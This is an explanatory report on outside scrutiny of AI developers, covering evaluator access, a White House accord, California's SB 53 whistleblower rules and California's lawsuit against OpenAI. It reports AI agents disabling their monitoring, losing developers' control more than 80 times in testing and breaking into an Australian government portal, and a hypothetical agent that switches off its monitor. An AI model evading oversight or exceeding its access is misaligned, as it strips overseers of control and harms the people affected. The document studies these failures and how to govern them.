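Anthropic's exclusions deserve the same scrutiny. It has a strong reason to withhold customer data, since its users never agreed to let METR read their conversations. But those conversations may contain the best evidence of how its models fail in practice and how they help criminals. Anthropic could give METR anonymised samples or let it run approved searches.

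Excluding model architecture entirely from outside evaluation is harder to justify, given the opaque designs that OpenAI's dismissed researchers warned about. METR can test how well Claude's written reasoning matches its behaviour, but it can't inspect the design to check whether Anthropic has made that reasoning less informative. One or two evaluators with no other clients could examine the design and report only on that question.

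Legal privilege could also let a company withhold more than its lawyers' advice. Companies often ask lawyers to lead the investigation after a serious incident, which can make the resulting documents privileged. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used privilege to keep incidents from METR. The company could reassure outsiders by promising to give METR the underlying facts even when it withholds its lawyers' advice.

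### The White House accord

Two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, six companies had accepted a weaker form of outside scrutiny. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight, according to the Associated Press.

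The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". The federal government might still stop buying AI from a company that ignored the accord, or investigate it. But this depends on how much the president cares about the accord, and he had rejected new guardrails for AI earlier that month.

OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitment under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements support that commitment only in part, because Apollo and Transluce will examine whether some of OpenAI's tests and monitors work, but an auditor would also need to check whether staff used them when company policy required it.

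Google, Meta and xAI have not publicly named an auditor or announced embedded evaluators since signing the accord. All three had worked with METR before then. Early in 2026, Google and Meta joined a trial in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents that developers used internally. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, they gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). xAI has given METR access to models and free computing, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

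In August, Google also tried a method that lets evaluators test a model without showing the company their questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the method. The model and the questions are placed in a sealed part of a computer, and both sides agree in advance on the code that will run there, so neither can read the other's secrets. In one trial, Singapore's AI Safety Institute contributed private questions designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The method stops a company from seeing the test and preparing its model for it, but it can't replace interviews or a search of incident records.

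The accord's board committees would also be less independent at Meta and at SpaceX, which owns xAI, because each company's founder can replace its directors. An outside auditor who reported only to such a committee and could not publish her findings would ultimately depend on the founder to act on them.

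## 2025 to December 2026: Whistleblower laws, required audits and California's lawsuit

Outside evaluators see only what developers agree to show them, and nobody can sue a developer for ignoring the White House accord. A law can give insiders and officials rights that a company can't withdraw. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report dangers. In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, though he relied on much older laws.

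### Who SB 53 protects

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The act protects whistleblowers on these terms, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

1. The employee's job must include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
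2. She must have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a breach of the act's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.
3. She must take it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another employee with safety duties who can investigate or correct the problem.
4. Her employer may not punish her for this or use a contract to prevent it. If it does, she can sue, and the court can award her legal fees if she wins.

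A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Ines, the tester in the invented case about nerve agents, would probably qualify. A colleague who found that a chatbot encouraged teenagers to harm themselves probably would not, because those harms happen in separate conversations rather than in a single incident.

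Most of a developer's staff have no safety duties. An older section of California's Labor Code protects them if they report a suspected breach of the law to the government or their superiors, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law. The Right to Warn letter had complained about this gap. Late amendments to SB 53 also removed contractors from its protection and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

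Large developers must run a channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This rule could matter at OpenAI, whose policy gives staff no direct route to the board's safety committee. But the process is slow for a case like Ines's, where the company planned to release its model in nine days and its directors might not have seen her report for three months.

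Developers must tell protected staff about these rights, either through a permanent notice at work or once a year in writing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) said developers must notify all employees, but the law covers only those with safety duties. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the reminders but thought the protections fell short overall.

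### A warning to an outside safety group

Noor, a hypothetical employee, tests AI agents for a developer in San Francisco. She finds that one has learned to switch off the software that monitors it, and fears that the next version could carry out a cyberattack causing billions of dollars in damage. She isn't sure she has understood the evidence, so she describes it to a friend at a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The developer finds out and fires her.

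SB 53 would not protect that message. Noor's job and her information probably meet the act's tests, but the nonprofit is not a permitted recipient. That would be true even if she were right and her friend understood the problem better than anyone in government. If she had sent the same message to the attorney general, the act would have protected her, even if she had never raised the issue with her employer.

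If Noor had also warned her manager, her lawyer could instead argue that the company dismissed her for that warning. If her friend worked inside the company as an embedded evaluator, the lawyer might argue that he counted as "another covered employee" with authority to investigate, because the act doesn't expressly require that person to work for the same developer. That reading is strained, because legislators probably meant colleagues. California courts also let people sue over dismissals that violate public policy, but Noor would have to persuade a judge that the policy covers private groups.

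Legislators had a reason to leave such groups out. An official who receives a report must consider the risks to trade secrets and security before passing it on, but a nonprofit has no such duty. SB 53 also exempts reports to officials from California's public records law. But an employee who is unsure whether a danger is real may want expert advice before she reports her employer to the state, and the act doesn't protect her until she makes that report.

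### What the law means for OpenAI's three dismissals

Noor's case resembles part of what happened to Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. SB 53 doesn't protect anything they told Ryan Greenblatt or METR, because Greenblatt works for a private nonprofit and METR is one. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, which may help him show that he broke no rule but doesn't give him legal protection.

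Their warnings inside OpenAI are more likely to qualify. By their own accounts, Korbak warned managers for months about the loss of monitoring, and Balesni spoke to a board member about limits on model design. To use SB 53, they would have to show that they had safety duties and that their warnings concerned a specific and substantial danger. OpenAI could reply that they were worried about a trend in research. Less is publicly known about any internal warnings Wang gave. They can't rely on their October letter, because they published it after OpenAI had dismissed them.

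They would then have to prove that the warnings more likely than not contributed to the dismissals, which is the ordinary standard in civil cases. If they succeeded, OpenAI would have to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

An example with invented percentages, which courts don't use, shows how much this helps an employee. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that Korbak's warnings contributed to his dismissal, and 65% likely that OpenAI would have dismissed him anyway for how he handled information. OpenAI would win if both sides had to prove their points by the ordinary standard, but Korbak would win under SB 53 because 65% falls short of clear and convincing evidence. OpenAI would also need to produce the evidence it has so far kept private.

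A judge can temporarily reinstate an employee while such a case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten colleagues into silence. Korbak has described that effect at OpenAI.

### Protection in Europe and a federal proposal

The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office, which enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. In the United States, Senator Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It went to committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

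| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees with safety duties | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors |
| Subject of the report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws | A breach of federal law, a serious danger to the public, or a security lapse that could let someone steal AI |
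| Permitted recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, colleagues who can act | Employer, public authorities and, in some cases, the public | Federal authorities, Congress, superiors |
| Remedy | Lawsuit, temporary court orders, legal fees | National courts; the employer must justify its action | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

Noor might be better protected in Paris than in San Francisco. The directive's preamble counts telling a civil society organisation as a form of public disclosure, which EU law protects in an emergency or after the authorities have failed to act. But she would have to reasonably believe that her employer had broken EU law, a condition SB 53 doesn't impose for a catastrophic danger. The federal act would cover many more workers than SB 53 and apply to developers in every state, but it wouldn't protect her message to the nonprofit either.

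Most staff at American developers work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but an American court would not apply the directive if her employer then dismissed her.

### What makes insiders report

Employees may not report wrongdoing even if the law protects them. In a 2010 study, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). In 82% of the cases where the employee's name became public, the employee was dismissed, resigned under pressure or lost important responsibilities.

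Financial rewards encouraged employees to expose fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such rewards are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in the sample and 14% of those in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs from other industries in other ways too. The sample also includes only frauds that were eventually discovered.

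SB 53 pays whistleblowers nothing, and offering them a share of its penalties would add little incentive to report. Thirty percent of the largest penalty for one violation is $300,000, while the average Anthropic employee holds shares worth an estimated $44 million. Even a junior employee with a small fraction of that could lose far more than the reward. Protecting whistleblowers' shares would therefore probably matter more to AI staff than a reward. SB 53's ban on retaliation is general and doesn't mention equity.

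Staff also need to know how their employer will handle a report. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish the rules of their internal reporting channels, and by January 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025, which covers whistleblowing among many other things, gave Anthropic an overall C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it isn't neutral, but it applied the same criteria to every company.

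### Who audits, and who pays

Regulators often use auditors as well as whistleblowers, because an auditor checks a company whether or not anyone complains. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety plans. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis explained that the delay would give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final act does not require these audits. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and how far they were involved with each new model, so it could comply by reporting that it used none.

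Other bills have tried to fill this gap. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on outside auditors. In California, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors, rules on their independence and a way for the public to report their misconduct. It would regulate audits that other laws require but wouldn't itself require any. SB 813, introduced the same year, would have the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, and would give a certified developer a defence if someone harmed by its model sued.

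SB 813 would give developers legal protection for accepting scrutiny from certifiers, which might attract companies that would fight a compulsory audit. But the certifiers would compete for developers' business, and a developer seeking that protection has a reason to choose the most lenient one.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this kind of conflict can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator on 473 factories. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors, and the rest were randomly assigned one. A central fund paid the assigned auditors a fixed fee, and a second team sometimes checked their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the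 pollution limit, and the factories assigned to them went on to pollute less.

The same design could work for AI if every large developer paid into a fund and a public body assigned the auditors. It would be harder to run, because a second team can repeat a smoke measurement more easily than a judgment about whether an AI system is safe. Only a few organisations can do the work, and one of them, METR, already works with several of the developers. Auditors could start by checking whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, which is much closer to ordinary auditing.

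### The first allegation under SB 53

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with that rating. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

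OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It had no definitive test of this ability, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project answered that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already led rankings of how well AI completes tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

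OpenAI's reading may have been the rule's original meaning. But a developer should clarify a safety rule before a model triggers it, and SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI instead explained the rule in the same report that relied on the explanation. The dispute also reveals a weakness in the act. Developers write the promises that California enforces, so it is harder to catch a company breaking a vague promise than a precise one.

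The Midas Project couldn't take the matter to court, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. His office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has announced no action over the model, which could mean it accepted OpenAI's reading, lacked evidence or is still investigating.

### California sues OpenAI

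After the Hugging Face attack, Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. He sued both OpenAI's business and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

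His first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models. His second claim is that this testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The nuisance claim depends partly on whether the risks of unsafe testing outweigh its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

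SB 53 might not have helped him much with the attack itself. The act mostly defines a critical safety incident by deaths, injuries or enormous damage, and there is no sign that the attack caused any of these. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute whether the attack met that test.

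OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Not all of the incidents were confirmed cyberattacks, and many may have been minor, but outsiders can't judge how serious the more than 50 undisclosed ones were without the details. In one known case, in June, an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

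Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding those details. He says the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If that claim reaches trial, the state could seek evidence about the September dismissals.

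OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, denied that the company had stonewalled. He said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also complained that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading developers had found. In a fuller statement to the Associated Press, he pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and to its stronger safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

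Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. This supports Pusateri's point about other developers and may make OpenAI look less unusual. It doesn't rebut the charge that the attack was foreseeable, because if every major laboratory knew about the problem, OpenAI had reason to expect it.

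### The orders and penalties California wants

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, surrender profits from the violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person a company misled. If a million users were misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. A penalty against the Foundation would come out of money meant for charity, which gives the state a reason to care more about the orders than about the penalty.

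It is uncertain whether a court will treat AI testing as a nuisance. California's courts accepted a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing its dangers, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. But Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021, partly because it didn't want judges to take over regulating products. OpenAI could make a similar argument about AI and add that its new safeguards have already dealt with the danger. The state could point to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had disabled their monitoring.

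No court had ruled on either claim by late November. On November 22, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported only that Bonta had repeated his accusations in a newsletter.

Bonta sued OpenAI despite AI's importance to California's economy. The state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. SB 53 most clearly protects OpenAI employees with safety duties who respond by reporting a catastrophic danger, because the law covers such reports to the attorney general.

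### Other states and Washington

Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. Eight states had already sued the company in a separate case on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

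The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, is investigating several AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but it generally can't fine a company for a first offence unless the company has broken a specific rule or order. Myrow noted that such investigations can take years.

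In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his own inquiry into the attack, according to Axios. Senate committees can subpoena documents and make executives testify in public. They can't punish a developer for unsafe testing or order it to change a model, but their findings can lead to new laws.

### What each body can compel

The bodies that watch AI developers have very different powers:

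| Body | Evidence it can obtain | What it can order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | What the company's directors receive | Safeguards, or a halt to a release | Relies on managers for information |
| Anthropic's trust | Notice of certain major actions, and what managers share | Nothing directly; it can replace three directors | Needs a fourth director's vote |
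| Invited evaluator | What its agreement allows | Nothing | The company sets the terms |
| State attorney general | Documents and answers, by subpoena | Nothing without a court or a settlement | Must show that the company broke a law |
| Court | Documents and testimony under oath | Changes in conduct, penalties, repayment | Slow, and limited to the case before it |
| FTC | Documents and answers, by legal demand | Changes in conduct, after its own proceedings or in court | Limited power to fine |
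| Congressional committee | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Nothing directly | Depends on the majority's interest |

The company's own oversight bodies can act faster than a court. OpenAI's committee could halt a release in an afternoon, while Musk's suit took 21 months to reach a verdict. A judge can issue a temporary order sooner, but only if the state persuades her that waiting would do more harm than the order. Courts also have to judge technical claims without staff who understand the models, so California will need expert witnesses.

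A court's advantage is that OpenAI can't choose the judge, limit her questions or end her access. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring, and that the exchange of evidence before trial might produce a fuller account of what happened. The state could ask for the safety committee's records from that summer, which would show whether the committee insisted on OpenAI's pauses or only heard about them afterwards. It could also ask how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal to message outsiders. OpenAI would probably object to some of these requests, and a settlement could keep the answers private.
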